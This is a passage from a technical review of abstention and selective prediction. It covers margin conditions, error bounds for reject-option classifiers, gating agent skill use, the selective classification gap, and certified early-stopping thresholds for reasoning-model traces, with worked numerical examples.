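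*Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses a smaller first term. A wrong decision never loses more than the error in the value estimate, so the paper replaces the worst possible loss with the average error, counting errors of δ or less as zero. In the example with δ = 0.05, 4% of the errors are between 0.05 and 0.10 and 1% are between 0.10 and 0.20, so this average is at most 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.006. The bound falls from 0.045 to 0.011.

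### When few cases lie near the threshold

The *margin condition* limits how many cases have values close to the threshold. It requires constants C and γ such that

P(0 < |V − r| ≤ t) ≤ C × t^γ for every t > 0.

A larger γ means that cases become rarer more quickly near r. With γ = 0, the condition places no restriction on the values. If the values are spread evenly around r, as in the table, the share within t of r is 2t, so C = 2 and γ = 1.

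If no error is larger than ε, only cases within ε of r can go wrong, and each loses at most ε in reward, so the total loss is at most C × ε^(1+γ). With smaller errors, fewer cases can go wrong and each wrong decision loses less. When values are evenly spread, halving ε from 0.05 to 0.025 divides the bound by four, from 0.005 to 0.00125.

This improvement requires a limit on the largest error, which training doesn't provide. If the operator knows only the root-mean-square error, Audibert and Tsybakov's bound is proportional to that error raised to the power 2(1 + γ)/(2 + γ). For γ = 1 the power is 4/3, so halving the error divides the bound by about 2.5.

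Audibert and Tsybakov study how quickly the loss falls as the number n of labelled cases grows, for classifiers without a reject option, where the threshold is 1/2. They show that the loss can fall faster than 1/n, and that estimating probabilities and then applying a threshold is not generally slower than choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors. Earlier work had suggested otherwise on both points.

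The main result assumes that the true probability is a smooth function of m features and that the cases cover the range of features fairly evenly. If β measures the smoothness and n is the number of cases, the estimation error falls like n^(−β/(2β+m)), and the loss falls like that error raised to the power 1 + γ. With two features, β = 2 and γ = 1, a thousand times as much data reduces the error tenfold and the loss a hundredfold. No method can guarantee a faster rate for these values. If the cases can be very sparse in some regions, the loss falls only about 32-fold.

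These rates are much slower for a probe that reads thousands of activations. Even with 100 features and the same β and γ, a thousand times as much data would reduce the loss by only 23%. A probe can do better if we also assume that the value depends on only a few combinations of activations.

If there is a gap around the threshold with no cases in it, the loss falls exponentially with n, since an error smaller than the gap doesn't change any decision. The loss can also fall faster than 1/n without such a gap, but only in unusual situations. In Audibert and Tsybakov's example, the true probability equals 1/2 at a single point and is below 1/2 everywhere else. The best decision is then the same for practically every case, so making it requires no estimate.

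The margin condition also applies when an operator estimates probabilities by asking a model the same question repeatedly. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (Zhang and Amini, 2026) studies systems that draw answers from several language models and return the most common one. The system learns how often to use each model from a set of questions, each with N answers per model. The error in each estimated probability falls like N^(−1/2), but under a margin condition the part of the loss due to limited answers falls like N^(−γ/2), apart from logarithmic factors. This is the estimation error raised to the power γ, not 1 + γ, because a vote is either right or wrong, so misjudging a question loses a full point however close the vote was.

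### What right-or-wrong outcomes reveal about the errors

The Herbei–Wegkamp bound depends on how often V lies near r and how often the errors exceed δ. The operator doesn't observe V, but can replace the first quantity with how often V̂ lies near r. As with whole traces, an error of at most δ can change a decision only if V̂ is within δ of r. The bound therefore still holds with P(|V̂ − r| ≤ δ) in its second term, and the operator can count those cases without labels.

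The size of the errors is harder to measure, because with one outcome per problem the operator can compare estimates with success rates only for groups of problems. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) separates the part of the lost reward that can be measured this way from the rest. Let c be the success rate of all the problems that receive a given estimate. If that estimate and c are on opposite sides of r, the system makes the wrong decision for the group as a whole and loses |c − r| per problem on average. This is the measurable part, and recalibration removes it.

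The rest of the loss comes from differences between problems within the group. If v is the variance of their true values, Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this part is at most

½ × (√(v + (c − r)²) − |c − r|)

and at least v − w, where w = (1 − c)(c − r) if c is above r and w = c(r − c) if it is below. If v is smaller than w, the lower limit is zero. In the earlier example of a probe that outputs 0.65 for an even mix of problems with values of 0.90 and 0.40, v = 0.0625. With r = 0.6, the limits are 0.045 and 0.102, and the actual loss is 0.10.

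Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate v by dividing each group into regions with similar inputs and comparing their success rates. This misses differences within a region, so the resulting upper limit may be too low. They tested the method on six language classifiers and 14 hate-speech datasets with 11 thresholds. Their estimate of the first part explained 88% of the variation in the reward gained from recalibration. Together, the estimates of both parts explained 83% of the variation in the gains from retraining the classifier's last layer. Accuracy, calibration error and other standard measures predicted these gains poorly.

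Without assumptions about how values vary between similar problems, one outcome per problem isn't enough to measure the second part. Barber (2020, *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*) considers intervals for V on each new case that must contain the true value 90% of the time, whatever the data are like. If no case ever repeats, these intervals can't become narrow, even with unlimited data. When every problem has a value of 0.8, Barber's result implies an average length of at least 0.75. Such data look exactly like data from a world where the model is certain to solve 80% of the problems and certain to fail on the other 20%, so a method that is valid in both worlds has to allow for values near 0 and 1.

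A language-model operator can partly avoid this problem by having the model answer each question twice. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be 1 if the corresponding answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Given the question, they are independent and both have mean V, so the average of (V̂ − Y₁)(V̂ − Y₂) over many questions equals the mean squared error of V̂. With only one answer, the average of (V̂ − Y₁)² also includes the randomness of the outcome, V(1 − V), which the operator can't separate from the error. In the example with values of 0.90 and 0.40, the two-answer average is 0.0625, exactly the variance v, and its standard error with 1,000 questions is about 0.007.

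The mean squared error is enough for a usable bound, because the large errors in Audibert and Tsybakov's version contribute at most the mean squared error divided by δ. Suppose the operator measures a mean squared error of 0.001 and finds 12% of the estimates within 0.06 of r. With δ = 0.06, the loss is at most 0.001/0.06 + 0.06 × 0.12 ≈ 0.024.

A few answers per question still don't reveal how often the errors exceed a given size. Zhang and Amini use the fact that n outcomes per question determine only the first n moments of the distribution of values, meaning the averages of V, V² and so on up to the nth power. For example, suppose the estimate is 0.8 for every question. In one case, half the values are 0.7 and half are 0.9. In another, three quarters are 0.8, one eighth are 0.6 and one eighth are 1. The first three moments are the same in both cases, so three answers per question give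 identical statistics. But the error exceeds 0.05 on every question in the first case and on only a quarter of them in the second. With r = 0.8, a system that answers everything loses 0.05 per question in the first case and 0.025 in the second. A fourth answer barely distinguishes them, because the chance that all four are correct is 0.4481 in the first case and 0.4484 in the second.

In a simplified version of their problem, Zhang and Amini prove that this ambiguity causes a worst-case loss of order N^(−γ), no matter how many questions the operator collects.

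### Acting only when an error band clears the threshold

*When Does a Skill Add Value?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each case its own error bound. A *skill* here is a written procedure that a user supplies to an agent. The agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools. Skills can help, but they also use tokens and sometimes make the agent fail. The true gain g is the agent's probability of success with the skill minus its probability of success without it. The system computes an estimate ĝ of this gain and compares ĝ with a threshold T, usually zero.

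Suppose the system also knows a half-width B such that |ĝ − g| ≤ B. Xu and colleagues define a three-way gate that uses the skill if ĝ − B is above T, skips it if ĝ + B is at most T, and abstains otherwise. The same gate works with V̂ in place of ĝ and r in place of T. With r = 0.8 and B = 0.05, a service would answer a problem with an estimate of 0.87, pass on one with 0.74, and leave one with 0.83 undecided.

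Every decision the gate makes is right as long as the band contains the true gain g. If ĝ − B is above T, then g is also above T because it is at least ĝ − B, so using the skill is right. If ĝ + B is at most T, then so is g, and skipping is right.

If the system abstains, T lies inside the band, so ĝ is within B of T. Since the true gain g is within B of ĝ, it is within 2B of T. The gate therefore never abstains on a task whose true gain is more than 2B from the threshold.

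A system without a third option can be cautious by using the skill only if ĝ − B is above T. It then never uses a skill that isn't worth using, but it may skip a worthwhile one. In that case ĝ is at most T + B, so g is at most T + 2B, and the loss is at most 2B. Comparing ĝ directly with T halves this bound to B, because a wrong decision can't lose more than the error, but the system may then use a skill that isn't worth using.

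Xu and colleagues don't assign a reward to abstaining, so their result doesn't limit how much reward is lost on undecided tasks. When the method abstains, a tutoring service could run the model a few more times before deciding.

All this depends on having a valid band. The system estimates the gain on a new task from similar past tasks, each of which the agent has run with and without the skill. The estimate is a weighted average of the observed gains. For the band, Xu and colleagues assume that the gains on two tasks differ by at most K times the distance between the tasks' text embeddings (numerical representations of their wording), plus a constant e. They then prove that, with 95% probability,

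|ĝ − g| ≤ K × (average distance to the past tasks) + e + √(7.38 × Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of past task i and nᵢ is the number of times the agent ran it in each condition. The first term shrinks if the past tasks include closer matches, and the last one shrinks with more tasks or more runs. Neither helps with e, which covers differences that the embeddings miss. For instance, a request to define a medical quantity and a request to convert its units may have similar wording, while a calculator skill helps only with the second.

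The outcomes determine the last term, but K and e are assumptions. Xu and colleagues show why some assumption is necessary. Suppose the agent solves a new task half the time without a skill, and either three quarters or one quarter of the time with it. Past results on other tasks could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the skill helps unless we assume some link between tasks.

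The last term alone makes the band useless in the main experiments. With six past tasks and one run of each in both conditions, the term is at least 1.11. A gain lies between −1 and 1, so the band always includes zero and the gate would abstain on every task. Three runs per condition reduce the term to 0.64. Reducing it to 0.10 would take about 740 paired runs for each estimate.

Xu and colleagues therefore use the plain rule in their experiments and don't test the gate. They ran three agents, based on Qwen-Turbo, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 4,825 tasks from five benchmarks. For each task, the system predicted the gain from up to six similar tasks in the same family and used the skill if the prediction was positive. Averaged over the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, the results were:

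| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never use the skill | 50.7% |
| Use it when the predicted gain is positive | 63.1% |
| Always use it | 64.0% |

The selective rule used 20.8% fewer tokens than always using the skill, but had a lower success rate in 12 of the 15 combinations. A rule based on the exact gains would succeed at least as often as always using the skill, so apart from sampling error, prediction errors lowered the success rate by at least 0.9 percentage points on average. In the best case, GLM-5.3-Flash on medical calculations, the selective rule reached a success rate of 88.3%, compared with 83.3% for always using the skill and 78.4% for never using it.

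Xu and colleagues also compared their rule with one that uses skills equally often but at random. With their rule, the agent succeeded 4.3 percentage points more often. Of this, 3.7 points came from using skills more in the groups of tasks where they help most, and only 0.6 from choosing between tasks within a group. An average over a group is much less noisy than a prediction for one task, which may partly explain why the first contribution is larger. With one run per condition, noise can easily hide a task's true gain. If the agent succeeds half the time with or without the skill, the gain is zero, yet a single pair of runs will show an apparent benefit a quarter of the time and an apparent harm equally often.

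### A small bonus for abstaining

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that doesn't require an accurate estimate for any individual case. The policy assigns each patient one of two treatments and is learned from data in which each patient received only one of them. It can also abstain, which earns the average of the two treatments' expected outcomes plus a bonus b. With two classes instead of two treatments, a random guess earns 0.5 on average, so the equivalent fallback reward is r = 0.5 + b.

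The method first finds the policy that performs best on half the data, along with others that perform almost as well. It abstains on patients for whom a near-best policy disagrees with the best one. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among the resulting abstaining policies.

Suppose two policies disagree on a share u of the patients, and one earns h more reward on average over all patients. Abstaining wherever they disagree earns the average of the two policies' rewards plus a bonus of b × u. This beats the better policy if b × u is larger than h/2. With b = 0.05, u = 20% and h = 0.01, abstaining earns 0.005 more than the better policy, so the system doesn't need to identify the better policy.

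If h is large, the data will show which policy is better. With n patients, a difference of roughly √(u/n) can go unnoticed, so the loss is about √(u/n)/2 − b × u. Whatever the value of u, this is at most 1/(16bn). This rough calculation gives the same dependence on b and n as Sawarni and colleagues' theorem, which limits the loss to

constant × (m × log(n/m) + log(1/δ)) / (b × n × κ²)

with probability 1 − δ. Here m measures how complex the allowed policies are, and κ is the lowest probability with which any patient could have received either treatment.

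Without a bonus, the loss generally falls only like 1/√n. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, a bonus of b = 0.05 lowers the loss from 0.01 to 0.002. For fewer than 1/b² = 400 patients, the 1/√n rate gives the lower figure. If the bonus isn't real and the system must choose at random whenever it abstains, Sawarni and colleagues' method still achieves the 1/√n rate.

Sawarni and colleagues call the bonus a "synthetic" margin because it replaces the requirement that few cases lie near the threshold. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) similarly describes the reject option in an earlier result by Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy as creating an "artificial" margin for classifiers. But Sawarni and colleagues' bound also uses an easier comparison than Herbei and Wegkamp's. It compares their policy with the best allowed policy that never abstains and so never receives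 the bonus, whereas Herbei and Wegkamp compare their rule with the best rule that may abstain.

This method needs just one outcome per patient, because it only has to estimate each policy's average reward. In a randomised trial, the researchers know κ and choose the allowed policies. If they have to estimate the treatment probabilities from observational data, the bound has an extra term, also divided by b, for the errors in those estimates and in the predicted outcomes.

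The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so a hospital can't use it to calculate how much a particular policy might lose. Sawarni and colleagues therefore add a test on separate data. They replace every abstention with the hospital's existing policy and adopt the result only if a 95% lower confidence limit on the improvement is above zero. In over 2,000 simulated runs, they adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With at least 1,000 cases, this method found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer, applying the same test to the best non-abstaining policy worked better.

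## Errors of ranking: what separates a selective classifier from the best possible one

An operator who fixes the coverage needs a good ranking of the cases, but not accurate numerical estimates. Rabanser and Papernot study how far such a system falls short of the best possible one, and why. They find that methods that reorder the cases can reduce the shortfall, but recalibration barely reduces it, even though many people expect recalibration to improve abstention.

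### The perfect-ordering bound

Suppose a classifier is right on a share a of all cases, and the system answers a share c of them. The *perfect-ordering bound* is the selective accuracy it would reach by answering the cases most likely to be right first, if it could tell right answers from wrong ones with certainty:

bound = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

With a = 0.6, a system that answers half the cases could in principle get all of them right. If it answers three quarters, some of its answers must be wrong, and its accuracy can't exceed 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. The *selective classification gap* is this bound minus the system's actual selective accuracy.

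Even a perfect ranking usually falls short of this bound, because most cases are neither certain to be right nor certain to be wrong. The table covers four cases with true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. It shows the bound, the accuracy when the system answers them in the best order, and how much accuracy the system loses if its score swaps two neighbours.

| Cases answered | Bound | Best order | Loss from swapping 0.9 and 0.7 | Loss from swapping 0.7 and 0.5 | Loss from swapping 0.5 and 0.3 |
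|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system answers two cases, the best order gives an accuracy of 0.8. If the middle two cases are swapped, the system answers the cases with values 0.9 and 0.5, and its accuracy falls to 0.7. Swapping the top two or the bottom two does not change the accuracy, because the system still answers the same cases.

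Answering a case in place of a higher-value one lowers selective accuracy by the difference in value divided by the number of cases answered, so each mistake matters more at low coverage. If a system answers 100 cases out of 1,000, ten such mistakes can lower its selective accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, compared with up to 1.1 points if it answers 900.

### Splitting the gap into its causes

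With the middle two cases swapped and half the cases answered, the gap is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Adding and subtracting the accuracy of the best order splits it exactly:

gap = (bound − best-order accuracy) + (best-order accuracy − actual accuracy) = 0.2 + 0.1.

The 0.1 is the *ranking error*, the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong cases. The other 0.2 would remain even with a perfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this remainder to two causes, which they define for a two-class classifier.

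*Label noise* is the average probability of the less likely class. If 30% of the photographs that look the same belong to one class and 70% to the other, no classifier can be right on more than 70% of them. *Approximation error* is the accuracy a classifier loses by picking the less likely class. For example, a prediction with a value of 0.3 is right 30% of the time, while picking the other class would be right 70% of the time, so the approximation error is 0.4.

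Theorem 1 of the paper states that

gap ≤ label noise + approximation error + ranking error,

where the first two terms are averages over the cases the system answers. For a gap measured on n test cases, the theorem adds a term for finite-sample noise, C × √(log(1/δ)/n), and the limit then holds with probability 1 − δ. C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

The published formula for approximation error is the average of |V − q|, where q is the true probability of class 1. This formula doesn't match the error's description, because it gives zero whenever the classifier picks class 1, even when that is the wrong choice. Suppose q = 0.4 for every case, the classifier always picks class 1, and the system answers 40% of the cases. The bound is 1 and the accuracy is 0.4, so the gap is 0.6. But the label noise is 0.4 and the other two terms are zero, so the theorem as written fails.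 Replacing |V − q| with max(q, 1 − q) − V, which matches the verbal definition above, gives an approximation error of 0.2 and repairs the theorem.

Rabanser and Papernot's proof separates out the ranking error as above, then shows that the remainder is at most the sum of label noise and approximation error. With the corrected formula, these two terms sum to the error rate among the answered cases. The bound is at most 1, so the gap can't exceed this error rate, and the inequality holds even without the ranking error term.

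The theorem therefore counts part of the loss twice. In the example, the answered cases have label noise of 0.1 and 0.5. Their average, 0.3, is already the whole gap, and the ranking error raises the total to 0.4. The double counting disappears if we average label noise and approximation error over the cases that a perfect ranking would answer. These have noise of 0.1 and 0.3, so the label noise is 0.2, and adding the ranking error of 0.1 gives the gap of 0.3. With this change, the terms add up to the gap whenever the coverage is no higher than the base accuracy.

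The finite-sample term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. With 1,000 answered cases, the measured selective accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability. At 10% coverage, a test set of 10,000 cases yields only 1,000 answers, so the low-coverage end of an accuracy curve is the least reliable.

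Rabanser and Papernot put everything else into a remainder, which covers training that stops short of the best parameters, tied scores, thresholds chosen on too few held-out cases, and data that change after deployment.

### When temperature scaling changes the order

*Temperature scaling* is the most common way to recalibrate a neural network. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe it as dividing all of the network's class scores by a single number, the temperature τ, before converting them to probabilities. This never changes which class the network picks. On the ImageNet photo collection, it reduced the calibration error of one network from 6.28% to 1.99%. (This error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar confidence.)

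If the score of the top class exceeds that of class j by gⱼ, the network's confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gⱼ/τ)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. With two classes there is only one lead, and a larger lead always means higher confidence. Temperature scaling then can't change the order of the cases, just as rescaling didn't affect the stopping rule when Davidov and colleagues refitted its threshold.

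With three or more classes, changing the temperature τ can change which images rank as more confident. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, the top logit for one image is 1 above both others. For a second image, it is 0.1 above one and 3 above the other. The first image has the higher confidence at τ = 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second has the higher confidence at τ = 3 (0.428 against 0.411). At a low temperature, the ranking depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next highest. At a high temperature, it depends roughly on the average gap, which is larger for the second image.

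Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. But the new order can last after a crossing. In the example, the second image ranks higher at every temperature above about 1.7. How often this happens and whether the new order is better depend on the data.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 ImageNet classifiers in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* and found that temperature scaling mostly improved both ranking and selective prediction. ImageNet classifiers usually distinguish 1,000 classes, which leaves more room for reordering than the datasets in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments.

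### Recalibration against reordering

Rabanser and Papernot trained three image classifiers: a small convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-50. They compared four ways of scoring confidence. The baseline is the highest class probability, and the second is the same probability after temperature scaling. *Self-adaptive training* revises the labels of uncertain examples during training and adds an abstain class. A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of five networks trained from different starting points.

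*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the paper, gives these results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The gap is an average over all coverage levels, and all results are averages over five training runs.

| Network | Measure | Baseline | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
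| CNN | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| CNN | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

The CNN results show the difference most clearly. Temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but reduced the gap by only 0.001. The ensemble left a higher calibration error than temperature scaling but reduced the gap by 0.021. On StanfordCars, temperature scaling lowered the CNN's calibration error from 0.110 to 0.025, but the gap rose from 0.176 to 0.177, while the ensemble reduced it to 0.159.

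This is good evidence that temperature scaling hardly helps an operator who fixes the coverage on these datasets. It is weaker evidence that the ensemble works by reordering, because averaging five networks also changes which class the system picks and usually makes it more accurate. That added accuracy could explain part of the reduction in the gap.

Changing the order doesn't always improve it either. Rabanser's thesis recommended binning the scores, or rescaling each class separately, to reduce ranking error. The later paper advises against both, citing *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024), which measured ranking by the AUROC, the probability that a correct answer has a higher score than a wrong one. *Histogram binning*, which replaces every score in an interval with a single value, made the AUROC worse, while isotonic regression did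 best.

Both methods create ties, which may explain the difference. If the cases with values 0.7 and 0.5 get the same score, a system that answers two of the four cases chooses between these two at random, and its expected accuracy is 0.75. The tie lowers expected accuracy if the original score ranked the two cases correctly and raises it if the score ranked them in the wrong order. Isotonic regression merges neighbouring scores only where the observed success rates are in the wrong order, whereas histogram binning merges all scores in an interval.

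### What the size of the gap depends on

The other experiments vary the classifier and the noise. On CIFAR-100, the average gap fell from 0.086 with the small CNN to 0.033 with the ResNet-18. The gap was also larger on images that human labellers disagreed about more. Rabanser and Papernot saw the same patterns on synthetic data, where they could set the noise and the classifier's capacity.

A weakness of all these comparisons is that the gap depends on base accuracy even if the score is useless. If a system with base accuracy a answers cases in random order, its selective accuracy is a at every coverage, and its average gap is a × ln(1/a). This is 0.31 at a base accuracy of 60% and 0.09 at 90%. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a smaller gap without ranking its answers any better.

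Rabanser and Papernot tested two language models, the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and MMLU, which covers many subjects. The score was the probability of the answer's first token. The last two columns come from applying the formula for random order to the published accuracies.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Average gap | Average gap in random order | Share of the random gap that remains |
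|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

Greater capacity does reduce the gap, as Rabanser and Papernot conclude, but the larger model's gap is smaller because it gets more questions right. Relative to a random order, it did no better than the smaller model, and its confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones about as well.

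They also split MMLU by how far humans and language models agreed on the answers. For the 4B model, the gap was 0.018 on average on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random order leaves a gap of a × ln(1/a), where a is the model's accuracy, so it would also produce a gap of 0.018 if the model answered 98.2% of the easy questions correctly. The gap from a random order is never above 0.368, so on the noisiest quarter the confidence scores removed at most 14% of it and were little better than random.

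Rabanser and Papernot compared scores for the 4B model. As with images, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error but not the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies lowered both.

The method of averaging over coverage levels can also change which classifier looks best. The average gap gives equal weight to accuracy at 5% and at 95% coverage, although a system that answers 5% of cases has few answers to get wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) proposes averaging the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. In the paper's benchmark of 13 confidence scores, this measure substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets. It is closer to the expected reward J, which also gives accuracy differences less weight at low coverage.

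### Using the decomposition as a sensitivity analysis

The decomposition can be used to find out what limits a system, by changing one part and measuring how the gap changes. Rabanser and Papernot list interventions for each term.

| Intervention | Term it mainly changes | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per case, removing mislabelled data | Label noise | Also improves training |
| Larger or pre-trained network | Approximation error | Often changes the ranking |
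| Separate network that predicts whether an answer is right | Ranking error | None on the answers if the classifier stays fixed |
| Deep ensemble | Ranking error | Changes the answers too |
| Temperature scaling | None with two classes | Can reorder cases when there are more |
| Larger held-out and test sets | Finite-sample noise | None on the system if the threshold stays fixed |
| Longer training, adaptation to new data | Remainder | Can change every other term |

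Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, which makes it hard to attribute a change to a single cause. The four cases illustrate this when the middle two are swapped and two are answered. If better training raises the value of the unanswered 0.7 case to 0.9, the selective accuracy stays at 0.7 and the gap at 0.3, but the ranking error doubles to 0.2 because the system now passes over a better case. If training instead raises the answered 0.5 case to 0.7, the ranking error disappears, although the score still orders the cases the same way.

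The gap can grow even when nothing has got worse. Suppose the system answers three of the four cases, and training raises the value of the fourth from 0.3 to 0.5. The selective accuracy is still 0.7, but the bound rises from 0.80 to 0.87, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.17. An operator should therefore look at selective accuracy as well as the gap.

An accuracy curve alone doesn't determine the ranking error. Suppose a system has an accuracy of 60% at every coverage. Every case may have a value of 0.6, so that no score could do better. Or 60% of the cases may have a value of 1 and the rest a value of 0, with a score that ranks them at random. The gap at half coverage is 0.4 in both situations. The ranking error is zero in the first, but in the second it accounts for the whole gap, and a perfect score would raise the accuracy at half coverage to 100%.

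With more than two classes, the curve can't separate label noise from approximation error either. If the classifier is right on 60% of a group of similar images, the best possible classifier might also be right on 60% of them, or on 90%. Several labels per image would help distinguish these possibilities.

For a language model, label noise also depends on when the system decides whether to abstain. In the "half of 24" example, no score can predict which operator the model will write, but this uncertainty disappears one token later, once the operator is written.

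To look for ranking error directly, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its internal activations. They then compared the squared error of these predictions with that of the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the small network's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for the baseline and for temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. (They plot the change since the first round of training, so an advantage that existed from the start would not show.)

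A large advantage can come from poor calibration as well as poor ranking, so it is not necessarily the "certificate of poor ranking" it has been called. For example, an estimator that outputs the square of the true value ranks the cases perfectly, but a network that predicted the exact value would still have an advantage over it.

If even the best possible predictor has little advantage, the ranking error must be small. Rabanser and Papernot bound this error by √(2 × advantage), but their proof drops a division by the coverage. The correct bound is √(2 × advantage/coverage). For an advantage of 0.001, this is about 0.06 at half coverage and 0.14 at 10% coverage. A small network trained on limited data may miss patterns that a better predictor would find, so if it gains no advantage, that doesn't prove the ranking is good.

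A cleaner test keeps the answers fixed and changes only the score. For example, an operator could use an ensemble's confidence to decide which of a single network's answers to return. The base accuracy and the bound then stay the same, so any change in selective accuracy comes from the ranking. If the new score raises selective accuracy at half coverage from 0.70 to 0.76, the old score's ranking error was at least 0.06, apart from sampling error, because the best ranking is at least as good as the new one.

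## Stopping thresholds certified on held-out traces

Held-out traces can provide a limit on how often a stopping rule will go wrong on new cases, which a ranking error measured on past cases doesn't. The operator picks an error rate to control, counts the errors that a threshold would have caused on the held-out traces, and uses the threshold only if the observed rate is below the allowed rate by a sufficient margin. The limit holds regardless of the probe's quality, but with a poor probe the system catches fewer bad traces or saves fewer tokens.

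### The highest score on each trace

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, want to stop models that are working on ill-posed questions, such as a word problem with a missing number. Their score is the number of phrases like "missing information" in the trace so far, divided by its length. The system checks this score every 250 tokens and stops the trace if it exceeds a threshold. A stop on a well-posed question is a false stop, and the operator chooses the highest acceptable rate of false stops, α. (In this section, α is always a permitted error rate, not the abstention rate.)

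To set the threshold, the operator lets the model finish n held-out traces of well-posed questions and records each trace's highest score. The threshold is the kth smallest of these maxima, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95, so four held-out traces have maxima above the threshold.

The proof assumes that the new trace and the held-out traces are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same stream of questions satisfy this. If we rank all 100 maxima from lowest to highest, including the new trace's, the new trace is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The system stops it only if its maximum exceeds the 95th smallest of the other 99, which puts it at rank 96 or higher. This covers five of the 100 ranks, so the probability of a false stop is 5%. Ties can only lower this probability.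 For other values of n, the same argument gives a probability of (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α. With α = 0.05 and fewer than 19 held-out traces, k is larger than n, so no threshold qualifies and the system never stops.

Using the maximum already accounts for repeated checks. The system stops a trace exactly when the trace's highest score is above the threshold, so each trace counts once, however many times it is checked. A threshold at the 95th percentile of all individual scores would stop far more than 5% of well-posed traces, because each check is another chance to stop a trace wrongly. The maximum also accounts for errors that persist from one check to the next, since the held-out traces contain them too. But the operator must use the same checking interval in deployment as in calibration. If the system were calibrated with checks every 250 tokens but then checked every ten,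 it could encounter peaks that the held-out maxima missed.

The proof does not depend on what the score means, so an operator could apply the method to a value estimate V̂. They would take 99 held-out traces that ended correct, record the lowest estimate on each, and set T to the fifth smallest of these. A new trace that would end correct then has at most a 5% chance of being stopped, however inaccurate the probe is.

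This 5% is an average over possible held-out sets as well as over new traces. An operator has only one held-out set, which may give a threshold that is too low. With n = 99, the true false-stop rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across sets, and it exceeds 5% for 44% of them. If the operator sets the threshold at the 98th smallest maximum instead of the 95th, the rate exceeds 5% for only 4% of sets. The higher threshold lowers the average false-stop rate to 2%, but it also makes the system miss more ill-posed questions.

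### The same limit with better and worse scores

Xie and colleagues set α to 5% and calibrated the threshold on 200 problems from GSM8K. They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each test set contains well-posed questions and ill-posed versions of them. These are the averages over the 12 models:

| Test set | False stops | Ill-posed questions stopped | Tokens saved on ill-posed questions |
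|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| UMWP | 5.5% | 48.7% | 41.1% |
| MiP | 3.2% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 2.6% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The exchangeability assumption roughly holds only for GSM-MC, because only GSM-MC consists of GSM8K problems. A rate of 5.4% is compatible with a limit of 5% because the test set has only 100 well-posed questions. The rule stops fewer ill-posed questions on UMWP because many UMWP traces end before the first check at 250 tokens.

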